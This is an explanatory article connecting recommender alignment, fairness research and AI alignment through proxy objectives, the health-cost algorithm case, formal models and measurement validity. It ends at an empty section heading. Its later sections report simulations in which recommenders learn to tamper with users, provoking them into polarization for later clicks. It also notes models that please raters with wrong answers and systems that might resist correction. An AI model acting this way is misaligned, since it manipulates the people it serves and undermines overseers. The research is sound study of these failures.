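# Attempts to connect recommender alignment, fairness research and AI alignment research

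## What are recommender alignment, algorithmic fairness and AI alignment?

Recommender alignment, algorithmic fairness and AI alignment are research fields that all study a kind of failure in which an automated system optimizes a measurable but imperfect proxy for what people want. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender alignment research tries to make this software serve the values of users and society, not just engagement, meaning the clicks, comments, watch time and other recordable behavior that platforms combine into a score. Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated systems distribute benefits and harms between people and groups. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend when nobody can fully specify that intention.

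The fields developed largely separately. Since about 2019, some of their members have tried to work together through shared research agendas, workshops, and organizations where companies, academics and civil society groups deliberate together.

### What each field studies

Recommender alignment is the youngest of the three fields and has no established conference of its own. Its papers appear at recommender-systems venues, as preprints and as reports from non-profits, and many have authors who work at companies. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) has authors at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, as well as academics in computer science, law and psychiatry. They asked how recommenders could enact the values of the people and societies they serve, and collected a list of such values, including usefulness, well-being, privacy and safety. On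 this view, a recommender fails if people keep using its feed but would not defend it if asked afterwards, or if the feed suits each of its users but harms everyone else.

Fairness researchers publish much of their work at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and the rest in law reviews, medical and economics journals and general computer science venues. They consider a system unfair when it treats groups differently without justification, and they have several formal definitions of this failure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) sort the main definitions into three families in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Calibration requires that people with the same risk score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Statistical parity requires that a decision fall equally often on each group. The third family requires that people with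 the same outcome have received the same average score, whatever their group. A single system generally cannot satisfy all three at once, so fairness researchers spend much of their work arguing about which definition suits which use.

AI alignment researchers publish at the large machine-learning conferences, in technical reports from AI companies and on web forums such as the Alignment Forum. They start from the problem that designers cannot write down the right action for every situation. Designers instead write an objective or collect examples of what people approve of, and the system may do well on those without doing what the designers intended. For instance, a language model that learns from human ratings can learn to write wrong answers that please a hurried rater. One response is to treat the stated objective as evidence of what the designer intended. In inverse reward design, which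 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-workers introduced, the system has to infer the true objective from the reward its designer wrote and the setting in which it trained. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the recommender paper by Stray and colleagues, so the fields share some researchers. Much of this research concerns future, more capable systems, whose mistakes might be harder to notice or reverse.

### How a feed is ranked

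In the simplified description by Stray and colleagues, a large feed selects items in stages. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a last step reorders the top-scoring items so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

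The score does most of the work. Models predict how likely this user is to take each of several actions on the item. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok formula of this shape, with terms for likes, comments, plays and expected playing time. X (2026) documents the same kind of sum for its For You feed, covering fifteen predicted actions. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that the user would probably block moves down. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day of discussion among academics and people from seven platforms. It reports that the full ranking often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

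Suppose two items compete for the top of a feed. A clickbait post has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.05 chance that the user would rate it worth their time. An article has a 0.10 chance of a click and a 0.60 chance of that rating. A platform that ranks by clicks puts the post first, 0.30 against 0.10. If the platform adds the chance of a good rating at equal weight, the article comes first, 0.70 against 0.35. With the weight on clicks fixed at 1, any weight on the rating above about 0.36 is enough to put the article first.

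Platforms do collect such ratings. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they are with its recommendations. According to *Beyond Engagement*, an account by the non-profit Partnership on AI of a workshop it ran in 2020, a platform usually then trains a model on the few answers it gets, predicts how everyone else would have answered, and adds that prediction to the score alongside clicks and likes. Five of the seven platforms in the discussion that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up were already using such surveys. But the predictions are rough. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, so the 0.60 in the example overstates what a real system would know.

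Milli and colleagues call a behavior value-faithful to the extent that users do it more on the item they would value more on reflection. In their simplest model, the best weight for the user is proportional to a behavior's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. For the two items above, the rating has a value-faithfulness of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the click has one of 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, which makes a click evidence against the item. But a rating should still get little weight if its prediction is noisy enough, which is part of why platforms rely on behavior. Netflix, for example, came to rely less on star ratings and more on viewing because it had much more data on viewing.

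Platform employees mostly choose by hand how much weight a recommender gives to each user signal, such as a like, based on experiments, user surveys and judgment. Their choices can have harmful effects. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a thumbs-up. It later found internal evidence linking the angry face's high weight to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

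### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

The click in the example is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users care about. Most metrics are proxies because nobody can record user value, health or safety directly. Partnership on AI attributes clickbait to the difference between what users click and what they value.

That difference can also grow. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a metric becomes a worse measure once people use it as a goal. Researchers have since separated several mechanisms behind the law and described some of them formally. Stray and colleagues give the example of a school where test scores start to decide who advances, so teachers teach to the test and a high score no longer means what it did. On a platform, the people who adapt to the metric are often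 those who make the content. Milli and colleagues cite leaked Facebook documents describing European political parties that felt a change to the ranking had forced them to make their messages more negative.

In Milli and colleagues' model, gaming does less harm. Two producers compete for one user and put equal effort into gaming the score. Their efforts cancel out, so gaming wastes the producers' time but leaves the user no worse off. This result assumes that each item's value is fixed. If the parties' account is right, the ranking changed what they published, so the assumption is too optimistic.

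Ranking by predicted engagement is good at keeping people on a platform, at least for a while. In experiments in 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook, though the ordinary feed in that comparison already used quality signals as well as engagement. Over longer periods, ranking by engagement can fail to keep people active. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years.

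### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The standard example in fairness research has the same elements but doesn't involve a feed. Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing, appointments and coordination. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one widely used product, which outside researchers can seldom do. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the program automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their primary care doctor for a decision.

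Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure too, since people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. But laboratory and clinic measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. The paper then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

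The software did not use race as an input. The disparity came from the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The goal was to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper attributes this gap to barriers to care and to how the health system itself deals with Black patients. As a result, the scores were close to calibrated on cost but badly miscalibrated on health. A more accurate cost model would not have helped, because its predictions would still have reflected the inequality in spending.

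To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table gives the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
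| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models perform fairly similarly by the ordinary measures, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Doctors' judgment did not make up the difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

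The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That reduction is for one measure of bias in the manufacturer's own data, and the improvement had not reached hospitals when the paper was published. It is still an unusually direct demonstration that a better target can remove most of a disparity without any special fairness technique. Medical records already contained a reasonable measure of health, whereas a platform that wants a better label than clicks has to ask people.

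### AI safety, AI ethics and joint results

Most alignment researchers belong to the larger AI safety community, and most fairness researchers belong to the larger AI ethics community. AI safety also covers misuse, the security of powerful models and tests for dangerous capabilities, and its researchers tend to worry most about severe harm from very capable systems. AI ethics also covers privacy, labor, transparency and corporate accountability, and its researchers tend to pay more attention to harm that existing systems do to particular people. Many researchers fit neither description.

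Recommender alignment overlaps with both AI alignment and algorithmic fairness. It took its name and some of its ideas from AI alignment, and it deals with products the public already uses, which are also the subject of much fairness research. The reading list that Partnership on AI gathered from its workshop includes both Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on AI alignment, and papers on fairness in recommendation. Stray and colleagues started from the view that alignment, fairness, well-being, human rights and several other frames are all about values, and did not try to reconcile their vocabularies.

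Reading the same papers is weak evidence that researchers work together, so attempts to connect the fields need a stricter test. A joint result is a published finding, method or system that involves people from at least two of the three fields and draws on methods or concerns from each. This excludes workshops that produce only a record of the discussion, and alignment papers that cite a fairness study but involve no fairness researchers. The health-cost study is as clear a case of a failed proxy as any in the three fields, but it does not qualify either, because its researchers came from medicine, public health and economics, and it involved neither recommender alignment nor AI alignment.

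## Do the three fields face the same problem?

Between late 2019 and early 2021, researchers in each field wrote a formal account of how a proxy fails. Jacobs and Wallach (*Measurement and Fairness*, 2019) studied bad measurement. Milli, Belli and Hardt (*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, 2020) tried to infer what people value from their behavior. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021) studied incomplete objectives. The later two papers cite Jacobs and Wallach, and the three accounts largely agree about how a proxy diverges from its target. They agree much less about whose interests the target should represent, and none of them models a system that changes what its users want.

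### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a person, the principal, who can change the world only through a machine. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the principal's utility rises with each of them. The principal can't write down the whole list, so they give the machine a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. A constraint limits which states are possible, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The machine raises the proxy step by step towards its highest possible value.

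Their own example is a feed whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four values. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

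Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so utility, the sum of all four, is 16. The recommender raises revenue and quality, and lowers diversity and well-being equally to make room. Utility rises to 20 when all four values reach 5, then falls back to 16 when revenue and quality reach 7 and diversity and well-being drop to 1. The proxy peaks when revenue and quality are about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are zero, where utility is 14.1. That last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and lowers the combined value of diversity and well-being by 2.

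The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which such a fall is certain and has no lower limit. It requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then, for any chosen level, however low, a machine that fully optimizes any proxy with a missing attribute will end up at or below that level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because where it fails, there is some proxy that a machine can maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

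Loosely, compactness means that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds if the benefit of adding more of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero, and some technical conditions are met.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the acceptable states, meaning those that reach the chosen level of utility. Slightly lowering an attribute that the proxy omits doesn't change the score, and it frees resources that the machine can use to raise an attribute the proxy does count. The resulting state scores higher than every acceptable state, so a machine that keeps optimizing has to leave the acceptable set to reach it.

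None of this depends on the machine's algorithm or on whether it intends anything, but it does require the machine to optimize all the way. The early gains in the feed example are real. The example is also milder than the theorem, because squaring makes very negative values count toward the limit too, so no attribute can fall below −10.

The paper examines two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, but the machine has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is for the principal to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react. If it can waste resources, the only safe policy in the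 worst case is to switch it off immediately. Stopping at 5 each would also have worked in the feed example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes a flawed objective.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine correctly measures the attributes in its proxy, while Jacobs and Wallach consider what happens when it doesn't. Automated decision systems often score what social scientists call constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. To score a construct, someone has to operationalize it, which means linking it to data through a set of assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct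 and its operationalization, and that computer scientists miss the mismatch because they treat the score as the construct itself.

Two kinds of test have been adapted from political science, education and psychology. The first tests reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar outputs. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience received an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though a teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year.

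Validity asks whether the number means what its users think it means, and it comes in degrees. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

- face validity: whether the scores look plausible
- content validity: whether the measure captures all of the construct and only the construct
- convergent validity: whether it agrees with established measures of the same thing
- discriminant validity: whether it is picking up something else
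- predictive validity: whether it predicts related facts that did not go into it
- hypothesis validity: whether it supports interesting hypotheses about the construct
- consequential validity: what happens to people when someone uses the scores

Checking a measure in only one way can mislead. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, but this would be weak evidence that they measure reoffending, since all the tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. Accuracy on new data, the usual test in machine learning, has the same weakness because it only checks whether a model predicts its label, which here is a new arrest.

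### Inferring value from "See less often"

Milli, Belli and Hardt applied this framework to a recommender. They treat the value of a recommendation as a construct, represented by a hidden variable V that is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and shares are evidence about V. They aim to rank items by P(V = 1 | behaviors), the probability that the user values the item given those behaviors, instead of by a hand-weighted sum of them.

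Nobody observes V, whether the user values an item, so the method needs one behavior with a known meaning, called an anchor. The Twitter study used pressing the "See less often" button as its anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value. It also assumed that pressing the button gives information about value whatever else the user did, that it doesn't lead to any of the other behaviors, and that, once someone has pressed it, the actions that led up to the press reveal nothing more about value.

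An example with invented numbers shows how an anchor helps estimate the chance that users value a notification they click. Suppose users press the button on 2% of the clicked notifications they don't value, and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.7% of all clicked notifications, then they don't value 35% of clicked notifications (0.7 divided by 2), so a clicked notification has a 65% chance of being valued.

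Suppose that people who have clicked are twice as likely to press the button on something they don't want, because they had to look before they could tell. A model that leaves this out might use a rate of 1%, and would then estimate that 70% of clicked notifications were unwanted and treat a click as evidence against value.

The result was very similar with real data from three days of interactions with Twitter's automated notifications. The assumed probability of value before any behavior was 0.5. A model with no link from clicking to "See less often" lowered that probability to 0.316 after a click. A model with the link raised it to 0.652 after a click and 0.932 after a reply. The model with the link also captured combined effects that an ordinary weighted sum can't represent. A long session was strong evidence of value (0.906) if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home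 screen, but weaker evidence (0.641) after a click inside the app, since the user was already there.

The inputs are still partly guesswork. To estimate some of the probabilities, the paper compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that none of the random ones had any value and half of the chosen ones did. It checked that the results fell in a sensible order, for example that a reply counted for more than a click, but did not test them against users' own accounts of what they valued. It also applied the method to notifications, not to the main feed. Even so, the paper can reasonably be called a joint result of the three fields, because Milli had co-written the paper on inverse reward design, Belli worked at Twitter, and the framework came from fairness research.

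### Two failures under three accounts

The terms in the three accounts correspond fairly well.

| | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Jacobs and Wallach | Milli, Belli and Hardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Utility over L attributes | Construct | Hidden value V |
| The stand-in | Proxy over J attributes, J < L | Operationalization | Weighted sum of engagement |
| How they come apart | Optimization drains the missing attributes | The assumptions linking construct and data are wrong | Users engage with things they don't value |
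| How to notice | Watch which attributes matter most as the world changes | Test reliability and validity | Choose an anchor and check what the model infers |
| What to do | Update the proxy, or keep missing attributes fixed | Revise the measure or stop using it | Rank by the estimated probability of value |

The health-cost algorithm, which predicted spending to find patients in need, fits the measurement account best, and Jacobs and Wallach use it as one of their main examples. The algorithm lacks content validity because spending reflects access to care as well as health. It lacks discriminant validity because its scores were linked to race in a way that contradicted what doctors know about racial differences in health. It also lacks predictive validity because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally sick. A hospital could have checked for each of these problems before using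 the software.

The omitted-attribute theorem fits this case less well. Places in the care program were limited, and patients whose serious illnesses cost little to treat lost them to others. But the ranking was wrong from the first day rather than going bad as cost was optimized harder. The theorem's proxy is a correct but partial statement of what the principal wants, whereas cost was a distorted measure of the one thing the hospital was looking for.

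The anchor method would need an event that almost proves a patient's need, such as an emergency admission for a condition that earlier care usually prevents. But people with poor access to care may reach the hospital less often than equally sick people with good access. Unless the model included a link from access to admission, it would have the same kind of error as the Twitter model without its link from clicking to the button.

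The theorem is more useful for a feed, because engineers do keep improving a recommender against the same metric for years and screen space is limited. Over time, it becomes more urgent to ask what is being sacrificed to improve the metric. The measurement account instead helps engineers ask whether the signals that go into the metric mean what they think. For instance, Milli, Belli and Hardt did not use Twitter's favorite button as their anchor because users pressed it to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation. If the platform recorded only clicks, they would doubt any measure of value built on clicks.

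### Who bears the error, and who sets the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has only one principal, and they leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. A principal who added up health across all patients would notice that the care program had chosen badly. But the sum would be the same whether the patients who missed out all came from one group or came evenly from every group, provided each lost the same amount of health. Fairness researchers consider those outcomes very different.

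The Twitter model considers only the person who receives the notification. If that person is glad to get a false rumor about someone else, the rumor counts as valuable. The model could also absorb users' prejudices. If users press "See less often" more on tweets by women, it will rate those tweets as less valuable. The paper suggests checking whether the measure varies with the sex or race of a tweet's author, but reports no such check.

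The accounts also differ on who may decide the target. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, the principal knows what they want but can't list all of it. In the Twitter model, the platform decides, because its designers define value by choosing the anchor and drawing the links between behaviors. Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold conflicting ideas of it and no measurement can settle which is right.

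Their example is the argument over COMPAS. Journalists showed that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than White defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in the other, and that in each group the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who will not reoffend in the first group (40%), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

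Better measurement would not remove this conflict. Someone has to decide whether it matters more that a label means the same thing for everyone or that innocent people in both groups face the same risk of a wrong label. Jacobs and Wallach object when researchers debate this as if it were a mathematical question, because that gives the people the system will be used to judge little chance to take part. Feeds involve a similar conflict, since users, advertisers, authors and people who never open the app all want different things from a ranking. The alignment model leaves out this disagreement, which is its largest gap as a description of the problems in either of the other fields.

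### When a recommender changes its users

All three formal models assume a fixed target. A feed can break this assumption because what people see affects what they later want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

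Designers often assume they can prevent this by training a system only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested this assumption in a game where a learner plays against its own previous move. One action gives more reward now, and the other gives more in the next round. Ordinary learners trained only on the current round mostly chose the immediate reward, as intended, though a standard method called Q-learning sometimes didn't. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often began to give up immediate reward for later reward, even though nobody had changed the reward.

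In a toy news recommender, the same training method raised accuracy and made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The proposed fix was to rotate learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple game but not in the recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan for the long term. These use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing content from the opposing side makes a simulated user more likely to click on their own side's content later.

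With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and it then benefited from the polarization this caused. It did something similar with every simulated user except the centrist.

In the simulation, provoking a user can increase total clicks. The strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so the recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks each time it provokes the user with a right-wing post instead of showing a left-wing one. If eight provocations raised the left-wing click rate to 75%, the highest the simulation allows, the recommender would lose 2.4 expected clicks and make up the loss within seven more left-wing posts.

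Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their test is whether the system would have learned to recommend something different if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. They distinguish it from reward tampering, which alignment researchers had already studied and in which a system interferes with the function that scores it. In user tampering, the scoring function stays as the designers wrote it and the system changes the user, who is part of its environment. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering therefore don't work for user tampering. They require that the system's observations contain no information about the user's true preferences, and a recommender without that information would have nothing to learn from.

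A different approach is to measure the influence and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. They compare these changes with "natural shifts", the changes that would have occurred if users had seen random recommendations. A recommender gets a worse score if users like its choices only because of preferences it gave them. In simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one trained for immediate engagement, which scored 40% worse than one with the penalty. The standard is deliberately cautious and would penalize a recommender that introduced someone to music they came to love.

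All of this evidence comes from simulations in which researchers gave users preferences that could change. The studies show that common training methods will exploit such users if they exist, but not how much real recommenders do this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured it.

If it does happen at scale, it undermines the Twitter method in particular. The paper recommends estimating the model again as behavior changes. But if a feed had gradually led its users to enjoy outrage, they would press "See less often" on fewer angry posts, and the new estimate would show an improvement.

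Automated decisions can distort their own data too. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that gave asthma patients a low risk of dying from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Relying on the model to reduce their treatment would have been dangerous. But how sick those patients are doesn't depend on the model, so doctors can check its predictions against their condition. A feed has to be checked against its users' judgment, which the feed may have changed.

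### Are recommender failures alignment failures?

Since the first attempts to connect the fields, people have disagreed about whether this work belongs to AI alignment. In their 2019 post *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on recommenders would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because the two share technical problems. Rohin, a commenter on the post, disagreed. He argued that the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and plans for situations its designers had never seen. He said recommenders don't do this, so anyone worried about AGI should work on AGI directly.

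One of the post's authors replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could find complex new sequences of actions that serve an objective and constantly faced new situations, whereas much alignment research used toy environments. Rohin still thought most systems trained with reinforcement learning were better described as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing systems. He also thought the evidence that recommenders cause harm was poor. The authors conceded this in October 2021, adding a note to the post that called the evidence "quite weak and speculative", but they maintained that their main argument didn't depend on it.

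Some alignment researchers treat recommender alignment and AI alignment as versions of one problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the harm from misaligned objectives. Krueger and colleagues argue that many worries about advanced AI center on incentives to influence the world, and note that any system trained on human feedback could do better by changing what the humans prefer. That would include a language model trained on people's ratings.

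The simulations show that this kind of harmful influence doesn't require a system that plans, which makes it hard to exclude recommenders on the grounds that they don't act deliberately. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used a simple learning method and trained repeatedly on the same five users. It was repeating what had worked, just as Rohin described, and it still learned to provoke people for later gain. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the learners weren't even trained to pursue future reward, but selection between copies was enough to make them act for later gain.

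But Rohin's objection does identify a real difference in how people find and correct the failure. A system that can make new plans may behave well in every test and then do something harmful that no test covered. It might also resist attempts to change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy works only if the principal can keep updating the proxy, and they say explicitly that the machine must not hinder this. Engineers at a platform can change a recommender's weights whenever they like, so if a bad objective stays in place, it is probably because it makes money or because nobody has measured the damage. Experience with feeds is therefore poor preparation for a system that resists correction, but it is relevant when a company has full control of a system and little reason to fix it.

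The measurement framework transfers most easily of the three accounts because it makes no assumptions about how a system works inside. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models that grade the output of other models, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) uses measurement theory to define unfairness in systems that generate text and images. The theorem applies to any system that keeps optimizing a partial objective under a shared limit. A feed fits that description much better than a single badly chosen label does. Recommenders and AI trained on human feedback share the problem of preference change, which so far has less of a counterpart in fairness research. Conflict over whose values should count is as serious for a feed as for a court or a hospital, but the alignment model examined here leaves it out.

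## How did recommender alignment begin as a shared project?

Vendrov and Nixon wrote their 2019 post for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. They argued that aligning recommenders was one of the best causes for the movement's programmers and product designers, mainly because the work would help with AGI. Over the next three years, people who ran feeds, studied fairness or wrote about media law took over the project, and AGI became a minor concern.

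### A cause for effective altruists

The post describes three better recommenders. One would filter out text that predictably makes its user angry. Another would let users describe long-term goals in ordinary language, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and adjust its recommendations slightly to help. The third would send users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time among politics, sports, entertainment and education, and let them set their preferred division.

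Vendrov and Nixon named five technical problems that recommenders share with AGI. An aligned system has to withstand manipulation, and intelligence agencies and marketers with far more resources than a company's own testers constantly attack feeds. It has to learn what people value from ordinary language. It has to make the most of limited human feedback, and platforms have feedback of every quality from millions of people. It has to explain its choices and ask people what they meant. Its designers also need to know how people make judgments, and platforms hold the largest records of actual human decisions. Because recommenders were already widely used, researchers could quickly find out which ideas worked.

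Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies had not built aligned recommenders, despite their potential usefulness, because the research was too hard and risky for any one company to fund, and competitors would share the benefits. They expected much more funding once someone showed that the research worked, as had happened in image recognition after the program AlexNet. They guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make that demonstration happen three years sooner. They also thought there was about a 30% chance that this account was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis.

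Their estimate of the benefits was openly speculative. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook and YouTube, or 100 million years of use each year. If alignment made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. For AGI, they used figures from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization for effective altruists, which put the risk at 3 billion QALYs a year and estimated that doubling the effort against it would reduce it by about 1%. They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1–10% of AGI alignment, and so reduce the risk by 0.01–0.1%. That would be worth between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, roughly the same as the direct benefit, although they scored the AGI benefit higher. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

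They also listed ways the work could backfire. People who got used to helpful recommenders might trust more powerful AI too readily. A company that can reduce users' anger can also increase it. A partly aligned feed might suppress anger that people ought to feel, for example about a genocide.

The comments raised more practical problems. An engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender didn't know what it would mean for the system to be aligned, or how anyone would measure it. If Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries people say they want and more subscribers canceled, the engineer couldn't tell what that would reveal about their true preferences. Rohin, the critic who doubted the connection to AGI, thought the proposed designs could easily go wrong. A model trained on too few examples of considered judgment might recommend something terrible that its examples didn't cover. People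 might use a natural-language interface to look for evidence that their political opponents are awful, which would increase polarization. One commenter suggested asking panels of ordinary citizens to set the policy. Rohin replied that this might help, but he had no strong reason to expect it to.

### Values engineering

*What are you optimizing for?* (2020) gave the project a research agenda. It listed as its authors Jonathan Stray and Steven Adler, of Partnership on AI, and Hadfield-Menell, of Berkeley. A writer for the blog Interconnects found the paper at a workshop on participatory machine learning, part of a large machine-learning conference. A later version, by Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), has nearly the same text but adds Vendrov and Nixon as authors. According to a footnote, their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions. They had therefore been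 authors from the start, and the agenda came directly out of the forum post.

The paper defines recommender alignment in terms of users, system designers and society as a whole, rather than the single principal of much alignment work. It explicitly leaves open whose values should come first.

Much of the paper describes what companies were already doing, which it calls values engineering. Designers first notice and name a problem, such as clickbait, and then find a way to detect it. Early clickbait detectors used simple measures such as dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a page before returning to the feed. Most large platforms later got better results by training classifiers on examples that people had labeled as clickbait or not. Finally, designers use the classifier to change what people see. They can add it to the objective when they train the recommender, prefer product changes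 that reduce clickbait, or demote individual posts when they assemble a feed.

The earlier clickbait post has a 0.30 chance of a click, and the article has a 0.10 chance. Suppose a classifier gives the post a 0.9 probability of being clickbait and the article 0.05, and the platform demotes clickbait by subtracting 0.3 times that probability from each score. The post falls to 0.03 and the article to 0.085, so the article now ranks first.

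Companies had used the same approach for more contested values. Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained a model to detect toxic comments. Twitter tested the model, and *The New York Times* used it to sort comments before human review. Such models can misread text in ways that depend on race and gender. Spotify defined a fair playlist as one with songs from artists at different levels of popularity. That definition addresses the problem of a few stars getting most of the attention, but a playlist with no women could satisfy it.

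Stray and colleagues thought this practice had worked for a variety of problems but was too reactive. Companies addressed problems one at a time, often after they had spread, and each fix took months or years. A fix could also cause a new problem that was harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time spent instead of clicks might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. And since the process started when a designer noticed a problem, it favored the problems and moral views of designers and their friends.

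### New metrics at Facebook and YouTube

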